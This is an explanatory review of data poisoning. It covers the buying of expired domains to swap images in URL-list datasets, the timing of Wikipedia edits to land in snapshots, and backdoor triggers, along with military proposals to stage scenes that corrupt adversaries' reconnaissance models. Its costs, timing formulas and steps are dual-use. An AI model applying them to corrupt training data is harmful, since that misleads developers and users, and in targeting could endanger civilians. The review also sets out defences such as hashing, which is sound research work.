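# Poisoning of web-scraped datasets and what it shows about deceiving military reconnaissance collection

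## How web crawling and reconnaissance supply training data

Data poisoning means changing what a machine-learning model learns by altering or planting items in its training data. Engineers give such a model examples instead of writing rules for it. The examples might be many thousands of photographs with labels such as "tank" or "truck", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Someone who can influence the examples can therefore influence the model without touching its code or the computers it runs on.

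The open web is an obvious place to poison training data, because developers of large models collect text and pictures from pages that other people own and can change. A few military writers have proposed a physical counterpart, in which a state that expects satellites, drones and ships to watch it could stage what they record. An enemy who trained recognition models on those recordings would end up with models that make mistakes. None of the proposals includes a field trial. There is more evidence from civilian datasets, and how far it applies to reconnaissance depends first on how each kind of training set is made.

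### From web pages to a training set

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages or images automatically. Developers depend on crawlers because they need so much data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how training sets grew from thousands of carefully chosen examples to billions of samples, far too many for people to inspect. Datasets this large reach their users in one of two forms.

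A URL-list dataset stores the web addresses of images instead of the images themselves. Its maintainer publishes N pairs (urlᵢ, cᵢ), where urlᵢ is a web address and cᵢ is the caption or label recorded for the image there at time tᵢ. LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, consists of five billion such pairs, and the images they link to total several hundred terabytes. Maintainers leave the images out partly because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. To train on the list, a user runs a program that visits each address at a later time tᵢ′ and saves whatever the server returns. The image is therefore downloaded after the caption was recorded, and in between the domain may have expired and passed to a new owner.

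A snapshot is a stored copy of changing content, made at a set time and reused for training. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls much of the web and publishes the results, both issue snapshots regularly. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same files. The data is vulnerable earlier, when the program copies each page, because a false edit that is live at that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site.

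Whichever form the data came in, developers then curate it by filtering out junk, removing duplicates and selecting for quality. The remaining data becomes the training set. An attacker's item can affect the model only if it is at the right address at the right time and gets past the filters.

### From observed scenes to a training set

Reconnaissance data passes through a similar chain. A headquarters or intelligence agency tasks a sensor (orders it to look at a particular place). The sensor's images go into an archive, analysts label some of them, and engineers train a model on the labelled images.

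In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) describes US efforts to automate the analysis of reconnaissance imagery. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite and aerial imagery. The best-known US effort is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than people could watch it. Maven's models find and label vehicles, equipment and other objects in the footage.

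Labelling for such models is slow and formal. Imagery has to meet standards for provenance (a record of where it came from), consistency and reliability. Images without the target often matter as much as images of it. The label "tank" is too coarse for targeting because the model has to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and analysts have to keep updating the labels as the other side modifies its equipment or changes its camouflage. The archive is scattered across classification levels and organisations, and secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need for retraining. Pierson uses all this to explain why American adoption has been slow. These conditions both hinder and help a would-be deceiver. The data is checked much more than web data, but developers can only get fresh imagery of an opponent's forces by watching that opponent.

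Military reconnaissance also gathers training data in peacetime. A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute asserts that adversaries already train ship- and aircraft-recognition systems on images of American vessels and aircraft at sea and in port. The training data doesn't have to be images. A 2021 article in Military Review, a US Army journal, explains how a targeting model would learn from signatures, the measurable traces a unit gives off, including heat, sound, radio emissions, and even soldiers' social media posts and contracts with local suppliers. The model correlates these traces with confirmed cases of the target, and its accuracy depends on how rich and correct those cases are.

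### What poisoning aims at

Definitions of data poisoning vary in breadth. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes tampering with training data, ready-made models, and the reference sources that AI systems consult. Only tampering with training data has a close parallel in reconnaissance. Hershkovitz also observes that an attacker may not need to break into anything, because it can be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to pick it up. This observation applies to reconnaissance as well as to AI systems.

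An attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on protecting military object detectors, describes the usual method, in which the attacker adds a small mark to certain training images so that the model learns to associate the mark with a class the attacker has chosen. The resulting detector might find every tank except those with a particular square painted on the turret. Another aim is a chosen error that needs no trigger, such as always mistaking one type of missile launcher for a cargo truck. The crudest aim is general degradation, which makes the model worse at its whole task.

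Any ordinary accuracy test will detect general degradation, but not a backdoor unless the tester happens to include the trigger. Hershkovitz points out that a backdoor can lie dormant until a crisis, while the defender has no way to be sure the model is clean.

The person planting an item often can't control how someone else will label it. Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps thesis on deceiving machine learning, reviews "clean label" attacks that avoid this problem. The attacker plants images that a human observer labels correctly, and the harm comes from another feature of the image that the model learns during training.

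### Decoys, camouflage and poisoning

Armies were deceiving analysts and commanders long before machine learning. The Modern War Institute's *Deceive or Die* recounts how the British built a dummy water pipeline before the Second Battle of El Alamein in 1942 to suggest a slow build-up in the south. The Germans misjudged the time and place of one attack, and the deception had served its purpose once that attack began. A poisoned model, by contrast, repeats its error whenever the same conditions recur, until someone retrains it on better data.

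Researchers call it evasion when an attacker fools a finished model without altering its training data. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* gives the example of an adversary putting a certain pattern on its vehicles so that a reconnaissance drone misidentifies them as civilian infrastructure. The effect ends when the pattern is removed. Strom imagines both poisoning and evasion being used against a military vehicle classifier trained on openly available photographs. The attacker could seed the internet with subtly modified pictures of vehicles before training, or change the camouflage or silhouette of the real vehicles afterward.

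Military writing often confuses poisoning a model's training data with evading an existing model. The paint schemes and removable structures that the U.S. Naval Institute article recommends are mostly ways to evade an existing model, although its call for the Navy to begin deceiving enemy algorithms now, in peacetime, sounds like poisoning.

One object can serve several purposes. A dummy tank deceives an analyst who takes it for a real one. If the image then goes into the archive with the label "tank", a later model will learn from it. But if the analyst recognises the dummy and labels it as a decoy, the deceiver has helped the enemy learn to recognise decoys.

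### Shaping collection

Shaping collection means arranging objects, activity or emissions so that an opponent's sensors record what you want them to. Armies have long done this. The newer idea is to use it to influence a model that the opponent will later train on the recorded data.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, suggest in *Military Deception* that AI could plan confusing displays that combine decoys, fake signal traffic and carefully placed genuine hardware. They also note that the side that hides has complete data on its own forces, while the side that searches must build its algorithms from whatever it manages to observe, some of it false.

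Jacob Simpson, writing in 2020 on The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, identifies an adversary's training data as the target for deception. Simpson reasons that developers will use simulations based on intelligence assessments of the enemy because no one has real data on future wars. Strategic deception that distorts those assessments would lead an adversary to "poison their own data". For models that keep learning from live observation, Simpson suggests staging false patterns of life (routines of flights or ship movements) until the model treats abnormal activity as normal. Simpson does not expect the initial advantage to last long, because the enemy's system would adjust once fighting began and real behaviour became visible.

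The clearest proposal, in Military Review, calls for teams to record everything a unit gives off during exercises and deployments, then mask or simulate those signatures during peacetime competition. One stated purpose is to influence the training sets that adversaries are building on American forces. The article also advises units to keep many of their masking measures for a real crisis, contrary to the army habit of training as one fights. If a unit practises its best concealment every day, adversaries learn to look for other signs, which may be impossible to hide in war.

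Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an article on "counter-data operations" in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. These operations include slipping corrupted examples into an opponent's data and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another on radar or in infrared. Inserting corrupted examples is poisoning, while the disguises look more like evasion, though images of the disguised vehicles could also end up in an archive used for training.

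These writers show that military professionals in several countries take the idea seriously, but none estimates how much staging it would take to change a model.

### The argument that peacetime poisoning is lawful

If shaping collection is to affect training, much of it has to happen before a war, so it matters whether a state may do it then. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, answers a related question under American law in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). Title 50 of the US Code defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without open acknowledgement of the US role, and secretly degrading a foreign military's AI fits that definition. A Defense Department manual lets the department's intelligence components operate in cyberspace below the threshold of armed conflict, although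 it names no particular technique. Special operations doctrine also includes "preparation of the environment", which means quietly setting favourable conditions before any fighting, and Conti treats poisoning as a modern form of it.

Poisoning carried out as covert action would require a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Conti also wants planners to follow three principles of the law of armed conflict, but acknowledges that these are not binding in peacetime and would apply as policy. Distinction would limit the poisoning to military systems. Proportionality would require triggers that work only in defined military situations, because a model that misidentifies a target may get civilians killed. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage. Conti claims less on this point than elsewhere in the article, saying that corrupted data may make misidentification statistically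 more likely but cannot ensure it.

This argument concerns domestic authority and leaves the position under international law largely open. The Lieber Institute's later *Year Ahead 2026* describes a growing mismatch between poisoning, which happens mainly in peacetime, and the structure of international law. The delivery route also matters. Conti focuses on cyber intrusion and human agents, ideally a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme, and mentions decoys and camouflage only as a supplement. A state that parks dummy vehicles on its own training ground does not break into a network or recruit anyone, so its legal position is probably easier, but Conti's article does not argue this.

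### Where the two pipelines correspond

The comparison between web poisoning and shaping collection rests on four correspondences.

| On the web | In reconnaissance | Does the attacker control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web page, or the image at an address | Observed scene | Yes, for the pages or places the attacker holds |
| Crawler | Sensor | No |
| Caption | Analyst's label | No |
| Dataset | Image archive | No |

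In both cases the attacker controls content but not the pipeline. Carlini and colleagues assume an outsider with few resources who can change what a small number of web addresses return. This person cannot edit the captions or add or remove addresses, and gets no help from the people who run the dataset. A state that stages a scene for an enemy satellite has far more money but similarly limited control. It decides what is visible and what transmits, but cannot control what happens to the recording. The analogy doesn't cover Conti's compromised engineer, who would have some of that control.

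The comparison between web scraping and military reconnaissance is inexact in some respects. On a URL list, the caption is already fixed when the attacker swaps the image, so the two need not match. A reconnaissance analyst writes the label after seeing the staged scene, so the staging must either fool the analyst or cause harm even when the label is correct. A website owner can also alter individual pixels in ways that people barely notice. *AutoDetect* dismisses such noise as unrealistic in a military setting, because armed forces guard their data and cameras, and instead examines visible patches, which an enemy could put on a physical object.

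The usefulness of the civilian evidence to someone planning or fearing a staged scene depends on how much money or effort an attacker needs to get a planted item into the training set, and on what lets the defender notice it.

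## Buying expired domains to change images in published datasets

Split-view poisoning means changing the content at a web address listed in a dataset after the dataset is compiled, so that later downloaders get different content. Carlini and colleagues introduced the term and measured what the attack would cost. In their version, the attacker buys web domains that earlier owners have let expire and doesn't need to break into anything.

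### How the attack works

The addresses in a URL-list dataset usually stay the same after publication, but each one contains a domain name. Site owners lease these names, typically by the year, and lose them when they stop paying. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual timetable for endings such as .com. The owner often has 30 to 45 days to renew late and then another 30 days to recover the name. Five days after that, anyone can register it.

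The dataset's list of image addresses is public, so an attacker can search it for lapsed domains. After buying one, the attacker sets up a server that returns a new picture at the listed address. Everyone who downloads the images from then on receives the new picture, and the attacker doesn't need to know when they will do so. People who downloaded their copy earlier still have the original.

Because the captions are fixed, the attacker has to choose addresses whose captions already contain the right words. To make a model mistake a particular photograph of a dog for an apple, the attacker would look for addresses on expired domains that have "apple" in their captions and serve the dog photograph at each one, so that the dataset labels it as an apple.

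Buying an expired domain is only one way to change the images in a dataset. Someone could also hack a website, pressure its owner or alter unencrypted traffic on its way to the downloader, and a domain's current owner could swap the images for free. Carlini and colleagues did not examine these routes. Domains regularly expire on their own and their prices are public, so this part of the problem is easy to measure.

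### What was for sale in 2022

The researchers examined ten datasets: three older collections of celebrity faces labelled with names, and seven collections of images and captions taken from web pages. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it didn't exist. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar (a company that sells domain registrations) explicitly offered it in August 2022. They left out domains that squatters already held for resale, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

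They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked down the list until they had spent a hypothetical $10,000. The table gives their results for six of the ten datasets. The image counts in the fifth column are the share for sale multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share for sale within $10,000 | Images for sale | Downloads per month |
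|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.48% | about 290 | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.79% | about 790 | at least 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.11% | about 3,600 | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.06% | about 245,000 | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.15% | about 1.1 million | at least 5 |
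| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.02% | about 465,000 | at least 7 |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired. An attacker can buy a larger share of an older dataset, but the old face collections are so small that even a large share is only a few hundred pictures, while a tiny share of LAION-2B-en is nearly half a million. Whether the older datasets are easier to poison therefore depends on whether the effect on a model is determined by the proportion of planted images or by their number.

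A dataset can also be vulnerable on the day it is published. The researchers checked COYO-700M on its release date, 30 August 2022, and found that their $10,000 budget could already buy domains hosting 0.15% of its images. The dataset's makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so some of the first domains they visited had lapsed before they published the list.

### The price of an image

In the study's best-known estimate, Carlini and colleagues calculate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2022 for $60 a year. That is about 40,800 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. Domains cost about $10 to $15 each, so $60 would have bought around five, and each must have hosted thousands of listed images. The low price therefore depends on a few large abandoned sites, and another buyer could easily get one of them first.

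The price per image goes up once those sites are gone. Raising an attacker's share of LAION-400M from 0.01% to 0.06% would have cost up to another $9,940 for about 204,000 more images, or close to 5 cents each. That is still very cheap, but more than thirty times the starting price.

An attacker who needs particular captions also pays more. Carlini and colleagues did a training run in which they replaced 1,000 images for each of ten target words, such as "apple". They looked for images that had the word in the caption and were on domains they could buy, and they kept the total cost of the domains under $1,000. That is up to 10 cents for each of the 10,000 images, compared with 0.15 cents for an image with any caption.

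Images in a small dataset cost even more, because each abandoned site hosts fewer of them. Spending the whole $10,000 on Conceptual Captions 3M would have bought images at nearly $3 each. In an informal check the following year, *what-is-a-falcon-anyway*, a GitHub user, lockfale (2023), searched Conceptual Captions for expired domains connected with birds. One domain cost $14.50 and hosted five listed images, or $2.90 per image, and another cost $20 and hosted one. An attacker could therefore pay from a fraction of a cent to $20 per image, depending on the size of the dataset and how narrowly the attacker selects captions.

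All of these sums are for a year's lease. The attacker has to renew each domain to reach people who download the dataset later.

### Who still downloads old lists

A poisoned address has no effect unless someone downloads from it. Most of the ten datasets were several years old or had circulated widely, so researchers might have been sharing existing copies instead of downloading the images again. To test whether people still used the original addresses, Carlini and colleagues bought, for each dataset, the three expired domains that hosted the most images and three others picked at random. They ran a server on these domains for six months from August 2022 and recorded every request, including its time, the full address requested and a scrambled form of the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet).

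About 15 million requests came in each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers that weren't downloading the datasets. The researchers used two rules to identify real downloads. The recall rule required a single IP address to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six. The precision rule required at least half of that address's requests to the researchers' domains to be for images in the dataset. A general crawler would normally fail one of the rules because it either skips most of the images or requests many other pages.

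The recall rule excluded far more IP addresses than the precision rule. In a typical month, 2,401 addresses requested images in Conceptual Captions 3M. The precision rule alone would have kept 2,007 of them and the recall rule alone 70, and 64 passed both. The published table gives a more conservative figure of at least 29 downloads a month.

Other evidence supports the count. The lists are in random order, yet most of these visitors requested the images in that order, which would be very hard to explain unless they were working through a list. Some finished in a few hours and others took weeks. About three quarters of the traffic carried a browser label written into the code of img2dataset, a popular free downloading tool. The label belonged to a version of Firefox that had been out of date since early 2020, so few of the requests can have come from ordinary people browsing.

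Over the six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. That total fits a six-month period better than a full year, because the monthly minimums for the ten datasets add up to 115, or 690 in six months and nearly 1,400 in a year.

The true number of downloads may well be higher. The recall rule excludes anyone who split a download between several IP addresses or downloaded only part of a dataset, which is how people mostly use the billion-image lists. For example, someone downloading LAION-Aesthetics, a smaller collection drawn almost entirely from LAION-2B-en, could pick up poisoned images without appearing in the count for the larger list. But the logs don't record what people did with the images, so a student trying out the tool and a company training a commercial model would each count as one download.

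Carlini and colleagues never served a poisoned image. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, which makes downloading tools skip the file. The downloaders lost nothing, since the domains wouldn't have worked if the researchers hadn't bought them. The front page of each domain explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody got in touch. The study shows that an attacker could have delivered images to hundreds of downloaders, but not that anyone trained a harmful model as a result.

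### Looking for a real attack

This weakness had existed for years, so somebody might already have used it. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners and whose images had changed since the dataset's release. They used registration records to find when each domain was last bought.

The original image files for Conceptual Captions 3M were available for comparison. Among domains that hosted more than ten images, a comparison by visual similarity found one suspicious domain, owned by a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison of the exact files found two more, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse temporarily and had re-encoded the images.

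LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original files. The researchers had only embeddings from a model called CLIP, which are lists of numbers that summarise what a picture looks like. They compared the embeddings from November 2021 with those of their own downloads in April and August 2022. By August about 183 million of the 408 million images had changed noticeably, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. They looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

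The search found no attack, but this is only partly reassuring. It covered two datasets and ended in 2022 or soon afterwards. In LAION-400M, the researchers looked at roughly one in a thousand of the domains with changed images. In Conceptual Captions, they ignored domains with ten images or fewer, although a patient attacker might prefer many small sites. An attacker could have passed the similarity test by changing pictures only slightly, or left little to find by restoring the originals before the researchers looked. The search also ignored domains that had never changed owners, so it would have missed a hacked website or a malicious original owner.

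Ownership has also become hard to check. Muzammil and colleagues, who work at Stony Brook University and the network security company Infoblox, note that registries and registrars now usually remove the owner's identity from public records. Someone can see that a domain expired and was registered again, but often not whether the owner changed. Re-registration is also very common. The researchers counted 1.5 million re-registered domains in 32 days in the summer of 2025. Infoblox's customers visited about 66,000 of them, and the researchers' system classified over 9,000 of those as malicious, most often as gambling sites. The system classifies websites by their appearance and code, so it would probably miss a blank site that returned altered pictures only at old image addresses.

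### Checking files with hashes

Carlini and colleagues recommend an integrity check as a defence. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The maintainer computes hᵢ = H(xᵢ) for each image xᵢ when first collecting it, and publishes hᵢ next to the address and caption. A downloader who later receives xᵢ′ from that address, which an attacker may by then control, computes H(xᵢ′) and discards the image if the two strings differ.

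Before the study, hardly anyone checked downloaded images against hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub included hashes, but their maintainers supplied no official download program. The researchers examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The LAION-5B lists also included a hash, but its makers had computed it from the image's address and caption, so it could not reveal a changed image.

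Carlini and colleagues then wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets now have SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three lists that make up LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that checks images against the hashes, but users have to switch it on. The original files for LAION-400M no longer existed, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. Any image that someone had replaced before that download would still pass the check.

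Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protections were missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade", and that three more datasets had come out without hashes since they first posted the paper. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that the result was unsurprising and probably had few practical uses for an attacker. Both objections have some force, since the attack is simple and a known method stops it, but it still works on people who download without checking.

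Users also have a reason not to check hashes, because doing so can discard much of the dataset. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again and compared it with the original files from 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites re-encode, resize and crop pictures or replace them with sharper versions, and a cryptographic hash cannot distinguish these changes from an attack. A user who insisted on matching hashes would have discarded 1.8 million surviving images and kept a third of the dataset. Judging by the search for attacks, practically all of those 1.8 million had changed for innocent reasons. Hashes are optional in LAION-400M because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

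Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M included from the start, are not a reliable defence against changed images because they were not designed to resist an attacker. A perceptual hash summarises the broad visual structure of a picture instead of its exact bytes, so a resized copy gets the same hash or a very similar one. Researchers have shown that they can adjust an image until it has the perceptual hash they want, and an attacker could do the same with a poisoned picture. An attacker who makes only tiny changes to the original might not even need to, because perceptual hashes are designed to ignore such changes.

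Perceptual hashes also reject many harmless changes. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used them to remove duplicates from a large image collection and found them unreliable for flipped, cropped or recoloured copies. The hashes of two such copies can differ as much as those of two unrelated pictures, so no cut-off cleanly separates copies from unrelated pictures. They did better with a neural network trained to recognise copies, but they were looking for accidental duplicates and didn't test it against anyone trying to fool it.

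### Datasets released since the study

People still publish datasets as lists of addresses, partly for legal reasons. *DEJIMA* (2025) presents a large Japanese collection of images with text. Its makers plan to release addresses and annotations because the licences on the original pages don't allow them to redistribute the images. The planned files contain captions, quality scores and the positions of detected objects, but the description doesn't mention image hashes. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, also uses addresses and metadata in place of the content, and cites LAION-5B as a precedent. It notes that European law is much less clear about redistributing a collection than about analysing one.

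*RefinedGAW* also extends the problem from pictures to text. It scores documents for quality, and users can select documents by those scores before a tool fetches whatever is now publicly available at their addresses. A new owner's text would inherit the old text's score. The release includes length statistics, which might expose a crude replacement, but the description of its contents lists no document hashes.

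Dataset makers who can't legally share pictures can still share their hashes, because nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026), for example, uses a test set that includes 50 face images whose licence forbids redistribution. It provides a source identifier and a SHA-256 hash for each one, along with a program that checks a fresh download byte for byte. This is easy for 50 images that sit unchanged on a public mirror, but nobody has found a way to do it for hundreds of millions of pictures on ordinary websites without losing a large part of them.

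People also continue to download from the older lists. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) describes a download of Conceptual Captions 3M from its original addresses in September 2024. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that 98.3 million of 128 million images were still available in CommonPool, a collection of web images distributed as addresses and text. It warns that downloading this way may expose users to data poisoning. However, not all the domains that hosted the missing images are for sale, because an image can disappear when someone deletes a page but the owner keeps the domain.

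Downloaders check for broken files, but these checks do not detect replaced ones. *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models* (2026) started with about 16 million addresses and discarded any that failed or took more than ten seconds to respond, leaving around 13 million images. *Theia* (Giano, Severini and colleagues, 2026) used more careful checks to recover 100,000 pictures from a list of disaster photographs. Its program saved a picture only after it had arrived complete, and rejected error pages disguised as images. An attacker's picture would pass these checks because it would be a complete and valid image file.

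Giano and colleagues then used AI models to describe the recovered pictures, and another model to check whether each description contained the disaster labels that people had originally assigned. That model found only 46% of the labels. The researchers attributed this to cautious descriptions and inconsistent human labelling. A picture that had changed since someone labelled it would produce the same kind of mismatch, and a few deliberate replacements would be hard to notice among so many mismatches.

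The web captions in older lists are often short or wrong, so dataset builders increasingly have an AI model write new ones, which makes the attack harder. Aubin and colleagues did this for the 103.8 million images in their collection, most of which come from LAION, COYO and Conceptual 12M. If an attacker had put a dog at an "apple" address before the images were downloaded, the captioning model would most likely have written about a dog. The attacker would then need a picture that also fooled the captioning model, much as a staged scene has to fool the analyst who labels it. This only helps if the builder writes the captions after the download. Anyone who later downloads images from a list that pairs new captions with old addresses is as exposed as before.

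Nobody seems to have repeated the full 2022 measurement. The closest attempt is lockfale's, from October 2023. After checking about half of the 112,843 domains in Conceptual Captions, lockfale had found 4,829 that had expired, or roughly 9% of those checked. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier study's 1.04%, which was a share of images, not domains. OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, an entry on a security wiki, reprints lockfale's exercise without a new count. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, repeats the warning about expired domains and urges organisations to verify what they download, but relies on the 2023 work.

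Today's price could be higher or lower than $60. More domains have expired as the lists have aged, but other buyers have had four years to take the best ones. Some of the lists have also changed. LAION withdrew LAION-5B after a study found child sexual abuse material among the linked images, and later put a cleaned version online, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reported.

Some dataset makers store the images themselves instead of relying on web addresses. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) uses copyright-free images and stores its own copies, partly because other people can change what a web link leads to. *TECCI* (2026), a much smaller test set, uses photographs taken by one of its makers. Both approaches require the right to share the images, which the builders of the largest datasets mostly don't have. A stored copy also preserves anything an attacker put on the page just before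 someone copied it.

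## Editing Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning means making a short-lived change just before a predictable snapshot, so that the snapshot keeps it. The attacker doesn't need to own a domain or control a page for long. Carlini and colleagues worked out the attack for Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and where volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes.

Quick reverting protects people who read the site, but it doesn't remove a false sentence from a snapshot that already contains it. Model developers mostly train on these snapshots, because Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages. Anyone who trains on the earlier snapshot gets the false sentence, even though the next one will be clean. Hashes stop split-view poisoning but not this attack, because the maintainer would compute them from files that already contain the false sentence.

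Some models depend on Wikipedia much more than others. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model. It makes up all of WikiText, a dataset for language modelling, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

An attacker who edits at a random moment will usually fail, because a volunteer will probably revert the edit before the next snapshot. So the attacker needs to know when the snapshot program will reach a particular article.

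### Predicting when the program reaches an article

When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Copying everything took nearly a day. The system sorted the articles by numerical ID, split the list into blocks and gave each block to a separate worker program. The workers ran in parallel, and each went through its block in order.

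Articles therefore had very different deadlines, so an attacker needed to know more than the snapshot's start time. An edit made in the morning could miss the snapshot because a worker had already passed that article, while an edit to another article that afternoon could still be included.

The start time was at least easy to find, since Wikimedia published live progress reports on its snapshots, and an attacker could look it up much as one can look up when a satellite will pass overhead. The workers also moved at nearly the same speed from one snapshot to the next. If a worker reached an article nine hours and twenty minutes after the start last time, it would probably do so again. In symbols,

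tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (sᵢ − s₀)

where t₀ is the start of the coming snapshot and tᵢ is the time at which a worker will copy article i. The same times for the previous snapshot are s₀ and sᵢ. For a snapshot that starts at midnight, the formula predicts that the worker will copy the article in this example at 09:20.

The attacker still has to find sᵢ, because Wikimedia didn't publish when it copied each article. It did publish the exact time of every edit, so anyone can check which edits a finished snapshot includes. For a single article, this gives only a rough estimate of sᵢ, since the last edit included and the first one left out may be several days apart.

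The researchers narrowed the range by using the order in which each worker copied its articles. Suppose the snapshot includes an edit made to article 5,000 at 10:00. The worker must have copied that article after 10:00, and every later article in its block later still. If the snapshot lacks an edit made to article 5,010 at 10:20, the worker must have copied that article before 10:20. It must therefore have copied every article from 5,000 to 5,010 between 10:00 and 10:20, including any that nobody had edited for months.

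They then fitted a straight line through these ranges for each worker and read sᵢ from the line. They didn't know the true time, so they measured the largest possible error, which is the distance from the line to the farther end of each range. This error averaged 27 minutes.

A second error comes from assuming that the offset will repeat. The researchers predicted the copying times for a new snapshot and compared them with the times they reconstructed after it finished. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes. Each snapshot ran slightly faster than the last, so a worker tended to reach an article a little before the predicted time. Allowing about half an hour for each error, the researchers estimated that an attacker could, on average, time an edit to within an hour of the copying.

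### The risk of editing too late or too early

An attacker has to edit the article before the snapshot worker copies it, but late enough that volunteers have little time to revert the change. The best moment depends on how long a false edit usually lasts.

To measure how long reverted edits had lasted, the researchers collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and looked for phrases that editors commonly use when reverting. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and took the time between the two as the edit's lifetime. Roughly 35% of the reverted edits had lasted more than 30 minutes, and about 32% more than an hour.

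The method probably understates how long bad edits last. If the vandalism came several edits before the revert, the calculation uses the time of a later edit and makes the lifetime too short. It also leaves out vandalism that nobody reverted. On the other hand, editors also revert honest changes they disagree with, and if they notice those more slowly than crude vandalism, the estimate for vandalism could be too long.

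The researchers combined the timing errors with these lifetimes to estimate how often the attack would work. Let Lᵢ and Hᵢ be the earliest and latest times at which the worker could have copied article i. The attacker edits at eᵢ, the predicted time plus an adjustment a, which is the same for every article and may be negative. With S(d) as the chance that an edit lasts longer than d, and N articles in all, the share of edits that reach the snapshot is at least

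A(a) = (1/N) × Σ S(Hᵢ − eᵢ), adding up only the articles for which eᵢ ≤ Lᵢ

The formula assumes the worst case for the attacker at both ends of the worker's possible arrival time. It counts an edit as too late if the worker could have come first, and it requires all other edits to survive until the latest time the worker could have come. The researchers tried different values of a, and the best one gave 6.5% of English articles.

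This is much less than the 32% of reverted edits that lasted over an hour, and the cautious treatment of the copying time probably explains much of the difference. The formula also allows only one attempt per article, although a real attacker could restore the edit after a volunteer removed it. One choice favours the attacker, because the researchers picked the best a after seeing the results. A real attacker would have to estimate it from earlier snapshots, though the researchers doubt that this matters much.

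Carlini and colleagues did not test the figure with real edits, because they thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia for an experiment. They told researchers at Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing. Their calculation leaves out bans and limits on how fast an account can edit, which they say would probably stop anyone from altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

The 6.5% figure is more useful when read as the minimum average chance that one well-timed edit gets into a snapshot. If the outcomes were independent, editing ten typical articles would give about even odds that at least one edit gets in. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 100 altered articles in one snapshot would need to edit about 1,540, each at its own time of day, and would probably run into the bans and limits. The paper's reviewers also questioned whether poisoning would remain feasible at scale.

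### Editions in other languages

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a multilingual dataset made from Wikipedia. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they couldn't get the snapshots they needed, and Tagalog because it had too little data. The minimum share of articles that an attacker could alter ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. It was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 languages.

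Smaller editions were often easier to poison because their snapshots were more predictable. A worker finishes a small edition sooner, so its progress has less time to drift from the forecast. A small edition also changes less between snapshots, which keeps the copying speed steady. Some larger editions, including Spanish and Italian, were about as easy to poison as the English one.

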